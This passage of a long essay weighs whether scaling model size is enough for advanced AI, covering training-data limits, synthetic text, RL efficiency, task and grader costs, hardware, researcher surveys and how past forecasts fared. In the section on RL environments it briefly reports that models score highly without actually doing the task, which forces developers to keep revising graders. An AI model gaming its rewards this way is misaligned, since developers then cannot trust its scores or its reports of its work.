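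The same question arises for whole companies. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones, and that they would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow the leaders. Besides distillation, they benefit from published research, leaked ideas and knowing that a method has already worked for someone else.

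## Which input runs out first

Developers have so far increased text, compute and expert help together, but all three are limited.

### Text for larger models

Under the Chinchilla rule, a model should be trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, so a model ten times larger needs ten times as much text. Mixture-of-experts models need more tokens per active parameter. Vladimir Nesov's *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, a forum post based on published experiments, puts the best ratio at about 120 tokens per active parameter for a model that uses an eighth of its parameters on each token.

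| Active parameters | Tokens for a dense model | Tokens for a mixture-of-experts model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion | 20 trillion | 120 trillion |
| 10 trillion | 200 trillion | 1,200 trillion |
| 100 trillion | 2,000 trillion | 12,000 trillion |

*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) estimates the stock of usable public text written by people at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The estimate excludes text too poor to train on and already allows for several passes over the rest. The central estimate is enough to train a dense model with 10 trillion parameters, but a mixture-of-experts model with that many active parameters would need four times the central estimate. A dense model with 100 trillion parameters would need twice the top of the range.

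Epoch AI had earlier expected high-quality text to run out by 2024. It raised its estimate of the stock of usable text about fivefold after researchers found that carefully filtered web pages could be better training data than books and papers. Evidence that models can learn from repeated text multiplied the estimate by another two to five. Another such finding could change it again.

Epoch AI gives an 80% chance that developers will use up the stock of training text between 2026 and 2032. Training small models on extra text to cut serving costs brings the date forward. With five times the recommended tokens per parameter, the stock lasts until 2027, and with 100 times, only until 2025. The chip designer Reiner Pope thinks leading companies may be near 100 times. According to Podcast Digest's *How GPT-5, Claude, and Gemini are actually trained and served*, Pope estimated from how much people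 use the models that one with about 100 billion active parameters is trained on 150 to 200 trillion tokens, while Chinchilla's rule would recommend 2 trillion. The companies haven't confirmed his estimate.

A company with no new text could still enlarge its model. Epoch AI estimates that enlarging a model while keeping its training text at 300 trillion tokens could bring gains equivalent to up to a hundredfold increase in compute before they level off. Developers normally use a hundredfold increase in compute to train a model with ten times the parameters on ten times the text, so at best, size alone would make up for one missing tenfold increase in text.

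Nesov expects companies to respond to the data shortage partly by building larger models. Nesov's post assumes a supply of 200 trillion unique tokens, perhaps half of them text. If data were unlimited, the compute projected for 2031 would suit a model with 12 trillion active parameters trained on 3,000 trillion tokens. Given the limited supply, Nesov instead projects 48 trillion active parameters and almost four passes over the data. That many passes may be too optimistic, since repetition starts to hurt mixture-of-experts models after only about two, according to the lecture slides *Synthetic data powering pretraining* (2026).

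### Text that models write

Synthetic text helps most where a program can check it. Suppose a model answers hard mathematics questions correctly 20% of the time. A perfect checker would discard every wrong answer, leaving training data much better than the model's usual output. For questions about history or business strategy, the checker might be another model that accepts 90% of the good answers and 30% of the bad ones. If 20% of the answers were good to begin with, only 43% of those it kept would be good.

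Developers can also have a model rewrite web pages that their filters would otherwise throw away. *RePro* (2025) explores this approach and warns that synthetic text tends to be less varied and less faithful to the real world. Careless use of it can cause model collapse, in which each generation of models trains on the previous one's output and gradually loses the rarer patterns in human writing.

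Some knowledge has never been written down. Tom Reed, formerly a researcher at the think tank GovAI, tells Transformer in *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* that running a chip factory or choosing promising research depends heavily on what people have learned on the job. Reed imagines every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wearing a camera and narrating their work. Even then, he says, collecting useful data would take months, and the first attempt would probably fail. Tom Davidson expects AI to need much less of this data, because an algorithm that learns efficiently in one field should also learn quickly in others.

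### People learn from far less

In *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026), Dwarkesh Patel compares how much language people and frontier models learn from. A person who hears and reads 2,000 words an hour will have taken in roughly 200 million by adulthood. Frontier models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, which is about 100,000 times as much as the person at 20 trillion and a million times as much at 200 trillion.

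Evolution could explain part of the gap, since newborns inherit brains shaped by billions of years of selection. Patel replies that the human genome holds only about 3 gigabytes, while the parameters of a frontier model take up terabytes. So the genome can't contain a pretrained network of that size. It could still contain very good rules for learning, but then the human advantage would come from something closer to the training regime than to brain size.

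People also learn through their senses, and counting that input raises Patel's figure for a person to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens. At 100 billion, a model trained on 100 trillion tokens has had only a thousand times as much data as a person. Patel answers that blind and deaf people are just as intelligent. But they still have their other senses, so this shows only that no single sense is essential. Sensory experience as a whole could still contribute a lot.

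Larger models do learn more from each token, and the human brain has about 100 trillion connections, perhaps 20 times as many as a frontier model has parameters. The Chinchilla formula suggests how much this could help. In a compute-optimal model, the loss from limited size is β/α times the loss from limited text. An infinitely large model has no loss from limited size, so it can have 1 + β/α times as much loss from limited text and still do equally well. The text it needs falls by a factor of

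(1 + β/α)^(1/β)

The saving is about 8.5-fold with the published coefficients and 7.1-fold with Besiroglu and colleagues' refit, and Patel rounds it to tenfold. The calculation applies the formula far outside the range of the data it was fitted to, but the saving would have to be at least a hundred times larger for model size to close even the smaller, thousandfold gap.

The sample efficiency gap may matter less commercially than it seems. A company trains a model once and then serves it to millions of people, so it can spend far more on training than anyone could spend on teaching one student. The model also learns about far more subjects than any person does. oneill c's reply, *I agree with Dwarkesh that the million-fold sample efficiency gap is real*, objects that the comparison measures the wrong learning process. Pretraining needs enormous amounts of data, but GPT-3 could already learn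 some new tasks from a few examples in its prompt, which is much closer to how an educated adult learns a new job.

### Learning after release

Learning from a prompt doesn't change the model's parameters. If a user explains how a firm handles its invoices, a model can follow the explanation while it remains in the context, the text that the model can read. Unless the explanation is saved, the next session starts without it. Developers can give a model files for notes, but the model has to record the right information and find it again later.

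In an earlier post, *Bits per sample*, Patel describes an entrepreneur starting another company. Very little of the entrepreneur's experience comes from whether her last company succeeded or failed, and most comes from what she noticed and thought about while running it. Patel says it isn't clear what the equivalent would be for a language model.

A long enough context might make such learning unnecessary, a view that Podcast Digest attributes to Anthropic's Dario Amodei. But chips have to keep data in fast memory for every token of context, which is one reason typical context lengths stayed at about 200,000 tokens for two years. A commenter on Nesov's post uses an estimate that people think at about 13 tokens a second, or 86 million tokens in a working year. At that rate, 200,000 tokens would hold about half a working day of thought, and a million would hold less than three working days.

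A larger model may make better use of its notes, but if its parameters stay fixed after training, it still doesn't build up skill on the job as a person does.

### At most one bit per attempt

A pass-or-fail score gives RL very little information to work with. An outcome with probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits, so unlikely outcomes are more informative. If a model succeeds once in a thousand attempts, a success carries 9.97 bits and a failure only 0.0014. The average is

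0.001 × 9.97 + 0.999 × 0.0014 ≈ 0.011 bits

For any success rate p, the average is

H(p) = p log₂(1/p) + (1 − p) log₂(1/(1 − p))

*Rollout Pass-Rate Control* (2026) finds the maximum by setting the slope, log₂((1 − p)/p), to zero. This gives p = 50%, where each attempt provides one bit.

| Success rate | Bits per attempt | Attempts per bit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.011 | 88 |
| 1% | 0.081 | 12 |
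| 10% | 0.47 | 2.1 |
| 50% | 1 | 1 |
| 99% | 0.081 | 12 |

In pretraining, by contrast, the model gets a signal at every token. Toby Ord estimates in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) that each token provides about 3 bits of information for most of the run. An RL attempt of 10,000 tokens provides at most 0.0001 bits per token, and one of a million tokens provides at most a millionth of a bit per token. On these figures, pretraining provides 30,000 to 3 million times as much information per token. The 3-bit estimate may be too high for today's models. GPT-6.2 Astra's loss of 0.761 on OpenAI's code equals 1.1 bits per token, and part of that is unpredictability that no model could remove.

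A stronger base model makes RL more efficient because the model succeeds more often. If better pretraining raises the success rate from 0.1% to 10%, each attempt provides 41 times as much information. Patel adds that each tenfold rise in the success rate takes roughly the same amount of pretraining compute. Going from one success in 100,000 to one in ten would take four such steps, and RL would be almost useless over most of that range.

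Increasing model size is one way to get that stronger base model, but with ten times the active parameters, an attempt of the same length takes ten times the compute. The extra compute is worthwhile if the success rate rises from 0.1% to 10%, since the information per attempt rises 41-fold. If the success rate rises from 10% to 50%, the information only doubles, so the smaller model learns more from the same compute. By this measure, size helps RL most on tasks that the smaller model almost never completes.

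### Few bits, but useful ones

Information isn't the same as ability, as Ord acknowledges. Much of what pretraining teaches, such as the exact wording of a hasty forum comment, has little value. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) bases its case for RL mainly on this point. RL provides few bits, but they all concern whether the model completed the task, and strong gains often appear within ten updates. In practice, RL also works better than training a model to predict every token of its own successful attempts, even though that training provides more information per token.

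According to the essay, RL still needs a strong base model. RL can make a small, precise change to what the model has learned, but it provides too little information to teach a language from scratch. The essay also argues that older game-playing programs, which learned mainly from rewards, gained little from more parameters because the rewards provided too little information to fill the extra capacity.

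Developers can also design more informative rewards. A program could give credit for each test that a piece of software passes, or a second model could score each step of an argument. *SFT v RL* (2025) points out that with a reward at every token, the possible information grows with the length of the attempt. So the one-bit limit applies to pass-or-fail scoring, not to RL in general. But Patel notes that DeepSeek had trouble finding useful intermediate scores for R1.

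Ord suspects that the shortage of information limits the range of skills a model learns more than how good it gets at each one. Pretraining covers thousands of subjects that nobody chose individually, while RL mostly improves the skills that developers select. If so, a company could use RL to train a model with superhuman ability in mathematics and still need separate training tasks for law, medicine and management.

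### Ord's estimates of the returns

In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord estimates the returns to RL from charts that OpenAI published with o1. On a school mathematics competition, a hundredfold increase in the compute used to answer raised accuracy from about 20% to 80%. A hundredfold increase in RL compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. Ord calculates that at this rate, matching the first gain would take 10,000 times the RL compute. He combines this with estimates of how compute used to answer compares with pretraining compute, and concludes that a gain like that from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take about a million times as much RL compute.

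Ord calculates that once RL uses as much compute as pretraining, another tenfold increase in RL compute multiplies total training compute by 5.5. Scaling up RL then requires a larger increase in total compute than it did at first.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) argues that the evidence for the 10,000-fold figure is thin. OpenAI's charts have few points, and the company had removed the numbers from the compute axes. Better methods can also improve the returns from RL compute. In Khatri and colleagues' experiments, each tenfold increase in RL compute produced more than twice as much improvement with their recipe as with a standard one, although at much smaller scales. The figure is better read as describing OpenAI's early reasoning models than RL in general.

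Epoch AI agrees that much of RL's benefit comes from longer outputs, which cost money every time someone uses the model. But it estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls by a factor of five to ten each year. In April 2025, o4-mini needed 43 million output tokens to score about 27% on a set of research-level mathematics problems. GPT-5.2 reached about the same score with 5 million that December.

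Ord also points to poor returns from scaling in general. In the 2020 experiments by Kaplan and colleagues, loss fell in proportion to compute raised to the power of −0.05. Halving the loss would therefore take about a million (2²⁰) times the compute. Smaller reductions take far less. OpenAI's loss fell by 16% between GPT-4o and GPT-6.2 Astra, which would take about 31 times the compute under the same law. Models became far more capable in that time, partly for other reasons. Ord accepts that companies may still profit if small improvements in accuracy make a model much more valuable.

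### Who writes the tasks?

RL also needs tasks and a reliable way to score each one. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* estimates the compute cost of a single task. With 64 attempts of 500,000 tokens each, at $15 per million tokens, the task costs $480 per training run, or $2,400 over five runs. Mechanize argues that spending this much compute on a carelessly made task is wasteful. Mechanize sells RL tasks, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the arithmetic is reasonable.

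Many tasks take place in an environment, a simulated workplace or program in which the model can act. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* reports that a copy of a shopping or delivery website often costs about $20,000 and that OpenAI has bought hundreds. For *An FAQ on Reinforcement Learning Environments*, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people in the field. A common worry was that models get high scores without doing the task, so developers have to test and revise the graders repeatedly. The FAQ also cites a September 2025 report that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year.

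Expert time may be harder to buy than software. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026) relays a report that Mercor, a start-up that hires specialists to write and grade tasks, had revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026. About 91% came from companies that develop foundation models, and roughly two thirds went to the specialists. At Mercor's average rate of $111 an hour, the specialists' share would pay for about 3.7 million hours of work, or several thousand people working full-time. Dagens PS's *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI* quotes Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, as saying that AI companies want three to four times as much work as Mercor can supply. CNA's *AI training startup Mercor valued at $20 billion in latest funding round* (2026) reports that investors valued the company at $20 billion in November.

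The tasks also become too easy. Bogdan Grechuk, a mathematician at the University of Leicester, writes problems for another supplier, Surge AI. Dagens PS reports that Grechuk designs problems he is convinced no model will solve for two years, enters them into the latest ChatGPT, and gets an answer within half an hour. In mathematics, a model can help write the next set of problems because a program can check the solutions. In fields without such a program, better models need better human judges, who are scarce. Peter McIntyre told Transformer that his company, which builds environments for several AI developers, struggles to find enough top specialists in attacking AI systems.

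### Memory, speed and price

A large model is also harder to run, because its parameters have to fit in the memory of a group of chips linked by very fast connections. Nesov estimates the largest model that typical hardware could serve at a useful speed each year, assuming that parameters take up half the memory and half a byte each. The last column gives the model size that Nesov thinks would make good use of that year's training compute and data.

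| Year | Hardware | Largest practical size (total parameters) | Size suited to training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Two H100 servers | 1.3 trillion | about 1.3 trillion |
| 2024 | One H200 server | 1.1 trillion | 4.2 trillion |
| 2026 | One GB300 rack | 20 trillion | 10 trillion |
| 2027 | Four Rubin racks | 83 trillion | 30 trillion |
| 2028 | Four Rubin Ultra racks | 442 trillion | 240 trillion |

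On these estimates, memory limited the largest models in 2024 but no longer does. Erdil also thinks companies were making their leading models smaller that year. The limits aren't rigid. A commenter on *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform* points out that DeepSeek runs V3 on groups of 320 chips spread over 40 servers. Nesov doubts this would work as well for much larger models, because the slower connections between servers would delay every token.

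Mixture-of-experts models can grow with less added computation than dense models, but with diminishing returns. *Token economics* (2026) cites experiments in which a model with 64 experts and 370 million active parameters performed about as well as a dense model with 1.3 billion parameters. The mixture-of-experts design cut active parameters by a factor of about 3.5 but needed far more memory.

Price is another limit. According to Nesov, Anthropic charges $10 per million input tokens for Mythos 5, twice its price for Opus 4.6. For a 2028 model with 240 trillion parameters, 7.9 trillion of them active, Nesov projects about $33 per million input tokens and $165 per million output tokens. Companies could charge that for valuable work, but RL would cost even more because it needs many attempts at every task.

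Chips can't serve users and train models at the same time. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimates that the number of tokens the world could serve is growing three- to fourfold a year, while demand seems to be growing about tenfold. So far, the leading companies have increased their compute faster than the world as a whole. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* predicts that this will become harder as they take a larger share of the total, and that their growth would then depend more directly on how many chips the world can make.

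### Limits on size and limits on training

| Limit | What a larger model changes | What different training could change |
|---|---|---|
| New text | Needs more of it, though extra size can replace some | Make better use of repeated and synthetic text |
| Learning after release | Makes better use of notes and context | Let the model keep learning from its work |
| Reward | Succeeds more often, but each attempt costs more | Give partial credit and start with easier tasks |
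| Tasks and graders | Makes existing tasks too easy | Use models to write and check new ones |
| Memory and chips | Needs more of both | Get the same ability from a smaller model |

Training text is the input most likely to limit model size first. On Nesov's figures, data falls short in 2027, while the hardware of 2027 and 2028 could run models larger than the available training compute would justify. The shortage also limits the claim about compute, because increasing parameters and text together requires text that may not exist.

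Training is already short of good tasks and graders outside mathematics and programming. A larger base model helps reinforcement learning because it succeeds more often, but only if something can recognise the successes. Learning after release has a different limit, because nobody has found a method for it and no amount of text or chips will provide one.

Compute limits both model size and training. A company with ten times as many chips could pretrain a larger model, run more reinforcement learning or serve more users, but it would have to divide the chips among these tasks. It could also use some to test new training methods, which may be the only way to find out whether the other limits are as strict as they seem.

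## What researchers expect, and how earlier predictions fared

In surveys, most AI researchers doubt that scaling up current methods will be enough. For a report on the future of AI research, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025) asked its community how likely "scaling up current AI approaches" was to produce artificial general intelligence (AGI). The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reports that 76% of respondents chose "unlikely" or "very unlikely".

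### What the AAAI respondents doubted

The question covered more than larger language models, though people often shorten the result to a claim that those won't lead to AGI. By early 2025, current approaches also included RL, long chains of thought and synthetic training text. Anyone who doubted that all of these together would lead to AGI should have doubted even more that extra parameters alone would. So probably more than 76% of respondents would have rejected the claim that a bigger model is enough.

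The figure doesn't show what respondents thought was missing. Some may have blamed the way developers train models, and others the transformer or the lack of a body. In the questions on reasoning, 61.8% estimated that symbolic methods, which work with explicit rules and logic, would have to make up at least half of any system that reasons as well as a person. That estimate is hard to judge now because language models have since proved major theorems, but with the help of proof checkers, which are symbolic programs. Whether those results support the majority's view depends on whether the checker counts as part of the system.

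The sample was also small and mostly academic. Of the 475 respondents, 67% worked mainly in academia and 19% in corporate research, and about a fifth were students. Respondents chose which topics to answer questions on; about 55% picked reasoning and 31% picked AI with a physical body. If the share for AGI was in that range, the 76% is a share of roughly 150 to 260 people who were interested enough in AGI to answer. AAAI prepared the report between summer 2024 and spring 2025, when the first reasoning models were at most a few months old.

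### Surveys and reports since then

The publication Cybernews asked a similar question in October 2026. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, all 103 respondents had published or contributed to AI research, and 52.4% of them thought AGI would need a fundamental breakthrough. Another 19.4% thought current methods were enough, and 26.2% thought they might be.

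The difference between the two surveys' figures, 76% and 52%, doesn't show that doubt fell, because Cybernews asked different people a different question. Some who would have told AAAI "unlikely" may have told Cybernews that current methods "might" be enough. Even a random sample of 103 would have a margin of error of about 10 points. The Cybernews answers also aren't fully consistent. Cybernews defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, and 22.3% said it already exists, about three more people than said current methods are enough to build it.

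In November 2026, a panel of experts convened by Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on AI credited scaling with the main advances of the past five years, according to Smith's (2026) summary, *AI100 Longitudinal Study Examines How AI Has Entered the Mainstream*. The panel also said that scaling is running into shortages of data and compute, which is moving the frontier towards reasoning and more compute per answer. It defined scaling as more compute and more data, and did not mention parameters in that definition.

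Constantin (2026), in *Stanford AI100 report*, presented the panel's findings on 10 November as a sign that scaling was hitting limits. Less than two weeks later, Pachocki published the figures showing OpenAI's pretraining loss falling steeply in 2026. The panel could still be right about the shortages, since better data and methods also lower the loss. But its account of the frontier moving away from pretraining looks incomplete.

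### Those who expect present methods to be enough

The leaders of the largest AI companies are the best-known optimists. When reports of disappointing new models appeared in late 2024, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied "There is no wall." Anthropic's Dario Amodei, quoted in *Next-Gen Models Show Limited Gains*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, also saw no evidence of levelling off, but conceded that progress could stop at any time. He said he checks whether each new model is better than the last.

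OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in 2026 that the company was "70 to 80%" of the way to AGI and would reach it within a couple of years. R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* reports that his reasoning involves training as well as size. He argues that a model with better pretraining makes fewer mistakes when it tries things out, so the later stages of training go faster. Shen and colleagues measured the same relationship in chess.

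In *Will scaling work?*, Dwarkesh Patel (2023) gave a 70% chance that scaling, better algorithms and better hardware would together produce AGI by 2040, and a 30% chance that language models, and anything much like them, would fail. Patel thought the outcome depended on whether models could learn from synthetic data and their own practice, because otherwise the shortage of text would stop them.

Altman has since bet that someone will find a new architecture that improves on the transformer as much as the transformer improved on the LSTM. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*, takes this as an admission that scaling has failed. That reads too much into it. Altman expects a better architecture to exist and thinks people should use AI to help find it, but this doesn't mean he thinks AGI is impossible without one, since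 a company that could reach AGI with transformers would still want a cheaper way.

### Those who want a new way of learning

Ilya Sutskever, who left OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, calls 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling. He says it is now "back to the age of research again, just with big computers", in a remark quoted by Transformer. In late 2024 he had placed the age of scaling in the 2010s, but he gave researchers the same advice then, to find the right thing to scale.

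Sutton, as described earlier, thinks agents have to learn from their own experience. Both positions fit the regime claim, since neither man objects to using a lot of compute. It would count strongly against them if a model trained in today's way, with its parameters fixed after release, learned unfamiliar jobs as quickly and as well as people do. A new learning method that did this with much less data than current models need would support them.

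### Those who want a different architecture

Before leaving Meta, Yann LeCun said that scaling language models would not be enough for human-level AI. His alternative is the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA). A language model predicts the exact next token, and some video models predict every pixel. A JEPA model compresses its input into an abstract description, then predicts the missing or future parts of that description. It can therefore leave out details that don't matter, such as how each leaf on a tree will move.

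LeCun wants to combine this with a second system that acts and learns from the consequences. Meta has tried part of the plan with V-JEPA 2, one of its JEPA models. A robot using the model moved the objects it was told to move, although it had never seen them before. LeCun's start-up, AMI Labs, hopes to build models that can predict the effects of an action before taking it, eventually in office work as well as in the physical world.

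Much of LeCun's JEPA proposal is a change in training, though people usually describe it as a new architecture. The model would predict abstract descriptions instead of tokens, which changes the training objective, and it would learn from actions, which changes the source of data. If it succeeds, it will be hard to tell whether the architecture or the training was responsible.

LeCun's supporters suspect that language models are unreliable on long tasks because they lack a good model of cause and effect. That explanation will look weak if language models become reliable at long, unfamiliar tasks without a change of architecture. Learning speed is another test of LeCun's view. Transformer's reporter passed a driving test after little more than 50 hours of supervised practice, whereas Waymo's cars have driven more than 200 million miles, plus billions in simulation. But Waymo's system isn't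 a language model, so the comparison is better evidence about deep learning in general than about the architecture LeCun wants to replace.

### What people who train models worry about

In *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (September 2026), Patel asked three people who build models to imagine that superintelligence hasn't transformed the world by 2036 and to name the most likely technical reason, leaving aside wars and bans.

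Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of Zyphra, which develops open models, thinks models might fail to generalise. They could become extremely good at everything people put into a benchmark or a training environment and still struggle with real work. The problem would be worse if nobody found a way for models to keep learning after release. Millidge considers this failure unlikely, partly because reinforcement learning already improves models on tasks they haven't practised.

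John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI and now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, expects weak spots to hold models back. A new model amazes people, some declare it AGI, and then after a month or so it starts to seem stupid. Each model fixes some weaknesses, but nobody knows how many more rounds it will take. Even if a model writes far more code than a person can, it may not make a researcher 100 times as productive, because the researcher still has to supply the judgement and check the work.

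Charlie O'Neill, who leads model training at Baseten, wondered how far today's combination of transformers and reinforcement learning is from the best learner that could run on a chip. Whether AI would soon improve itself rapidly depends on how much room for improvement the current approach leaves. Many people assume it would once it was only slightly better than every human researcher, since a company could run hundreds of thousands of copies.

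All three were asked what would go wrong in a world where companies had presumably kept building larger models, and they named problems that could remain anyway. None of them said that models would have too few parameters, although a larger model might well help with Schulman's weak spots and could generalise better too.

### Predictions about scaling

In June 2024, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor wrote that there was "virtually no chance that scaling alone will lead to AGI". By scaling they meant larger models, more data and more compute. Nothing since then has tested their prediction, because no company has scaled pretraining alone. The models that now solve open mathematical problems went through extensive reinforcement learning and write long chains of thought, so their results don't show whether scaling alone would have been enough.

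Some of their other remarks are easier to check. They noticed that companies were under pressure to make models smaller, which was true in 2024, although Anthropic later built a model larger than Opus. They thought training on a model's own attempts would work well only in certain fields, and suggested programming as one of them, which was a good prediction. They also said pretraining might already have reached its limit, but OpenAI's later losses show that it hadn't.

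In late 2024, OpenAI employees told journalists that Orion, later released as GPT-4.5, had matched GPT-4 a quarter of the way through training but ended up improving on it by much less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Google's next Gemini and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Opus had reportedly disappointed too. Losses published in 2026 partly support these reports, since GPT-4.5's loss was only slightly lower than GPT-4's.

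The comparison was a little unfair, however, because Orion (GPT-4.5) was meant to be roughly a tenfold step up from GPT-4, not a hundredfold one. A smaller gain was to be expected. Altman was right that capabilities hadn't hit a wall, since o1 and o3 soon improved on GPT-4o with about the same loss. But most of the gains that followed came from RL. This is evidence against the size claim as a description of 2025, though it doesn't show what GPT-4.5 would have achieved with the same RL as o3.

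Patel's 2023 post is written as a debate between a believer and a sceptic, both of whom made predictions that can now be checked. The sceptic inferred from the scaling curves that training an AI to write a scientific paper would take 10³⁵ operations and about 100,000 times more data than existed. By October 2026, AI had solved hundreds of open mathematical problems, and the largest training runs had used an estimated 10²⁷ operations, a hundred-millionth of the sceptic's figure. Mathematics is a favourable case because a program can check the answers, but the sceptic's estimate was still far too pessimistic.

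The sceptic's method assumed that models would go on learning mainly by predicting text. Pure prediction may indeed need 10³⁵ operations to get that far, but this will probably never be tested, because reinforcement learning turned out to need far less computation.

Patel's believer had expected something like this, arguing that if a model succeeds at a task once in 100 attempts, RL can reward that success and raise the rate to 10 in 100 and then 90. Developers have since done this with mathematics and programming. The believer also argued that a trend that had held over eight orders of magnitude of compute should hold over the next eight. The runs of 2026 cover fewer than two of the next eight, so that prediction remains largely untested.

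Gwern's 2020 sketch of an RL agent built around a model with 100 times GPT-3's size and data was closer to a forecast of the whole system. That much data would be 30 trillion tokens, well within the range that frontier models now use, and RL on large numbers of tasks is now standard. The model would have 17.5 trillion parameters. Companies keep the sizes of their best models secret, so the prediction about size, which matters most here, can't be checked.

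### Todd's scoring of AI forecasts

Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, were among those who underestimated progress most. AI experts did somewhat better. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, but anyone who had taken their six-month predictions to mean six to 18 months would have done well.

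| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that models complete 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
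| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (median of AI researchers) | Apparently September 2026 |

The last row is the most striking. The researchers answered in December 2024 and had in mind problems such as the Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a $1 million prize. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one of those in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years. Todd had given this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027, because he expected a larger gap between AI's ability to answer hard questions with known answers and its ability to find new ideas.

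Todd gives two main reasons his early forecasts underestimated the pace of progress. Progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 it wasn't clear whether the faster trend would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. He had also expected benchmark scores to rise by about the same number of points each year. On a logarithmic scale, a rise from 2% to 4% is as large as one from 10% to 20%, so a score growing at a steady rate can gain few points at first.

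Some forecasts seem to have been accurate or too high. Todd's forecast that the frontier companies' revenue would reach $225 billion by the end of 2026 now looks too high. Most forecasters, including Todd, expected little effect on GDP and employment by this point, which Todd considers correct. Forecasts for a single year have also been more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast for FrontierMath was 40% and the result was 40.7%. For simple tasks on a computer, the median forecast was 60% and the result was 72.6%. The largest miss was 20 points, on a cybersecurity benchmark.

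*AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI reaches superintelligence within a few years, predicted faster progress than has occurred. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in February that progress on measurable predictions was about 65% of the scenario's pace, and raised this to 75% in July. At 65%, the scenario's rapid advance from fully automated coding to superintelligence would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. They expected growth in compute and research staff to slow, which would delay that advance unless research done by AI made up the difference.

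None of this shows whether size is enough for superintelligence. Todd's case for rapid progress rested on pretraining, RL, more compute per answer and software that lets models work as agents. All four kept improving, so the fact that he was right about the speed doesn't show which of them was responsible. *AI 2027* depends on AI taking over AI research, and parameter counts have no special role in its forecast. The scores are mainly a reason to distrust confident claims that some ability is decades away.

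### How far to trust expert opinion

Nearly everyone quoted here has something to gain. OpenAI and Anthropic raise money by promising that their methods will keep working, while Sutskever and LeCun raise it by promising that something else will work better. Marcus has criticised deep learning for many years. These interests don't make them wrong, and the company leaders predicted timing better than forecasters with less at stake. But remarks that don't help the speaker, such as Amodei's concession that progress could stop at any time, deserve more weight.

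Changing definitions make it easy for people to claim they were right. Nvidia's Jensen Huang said in 2026 that AGI had already arrived, but he meant an agent that could build a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars. He put the chance of 100,000 such agents building a company like Nvidia at zero. Schulman would presumably describe the same models as impressive but still short of AGI. A prediction that scaling will or won't lead to AGI is of little use unless the forecaster specifies what the system should be able to do.

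Dates from surveys are even less reliable. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) describes a December 2024 survey by the research group AI Impacts, which also produced the 2054 estimate. Its 1,580 respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. That date was 2061 in the 2016 survey and 2047 in the 2023 survey. When the researchers asked a question that sounds nearly the same, about when machines would be able to take over every occupation, the date was 2098.

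The mathematics estimate doesn't fit well with the first date either. If machines outdid every mathematician by 2042, it would be odd for them to need another 12 years to solve a famous problem. Respondents probably considered each question separately, without a consistent forecast in mind.

The people with the least to gain also tend to know the least about frontier models. AI Impacts invited researchers who had published in leading venues to take its survey, and believes it under-represented staff at frontier companies because those companies now publish less. Patel noticed this decline in 2023, when a friend at one of the companies complained that nothing worth reading came out any more. Academics can judge published methods well, but they can't look up how many parameters Fable 5.2 has or what happened when a company trained two base models with the same RL, and most of the people who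 can aren't free to say.
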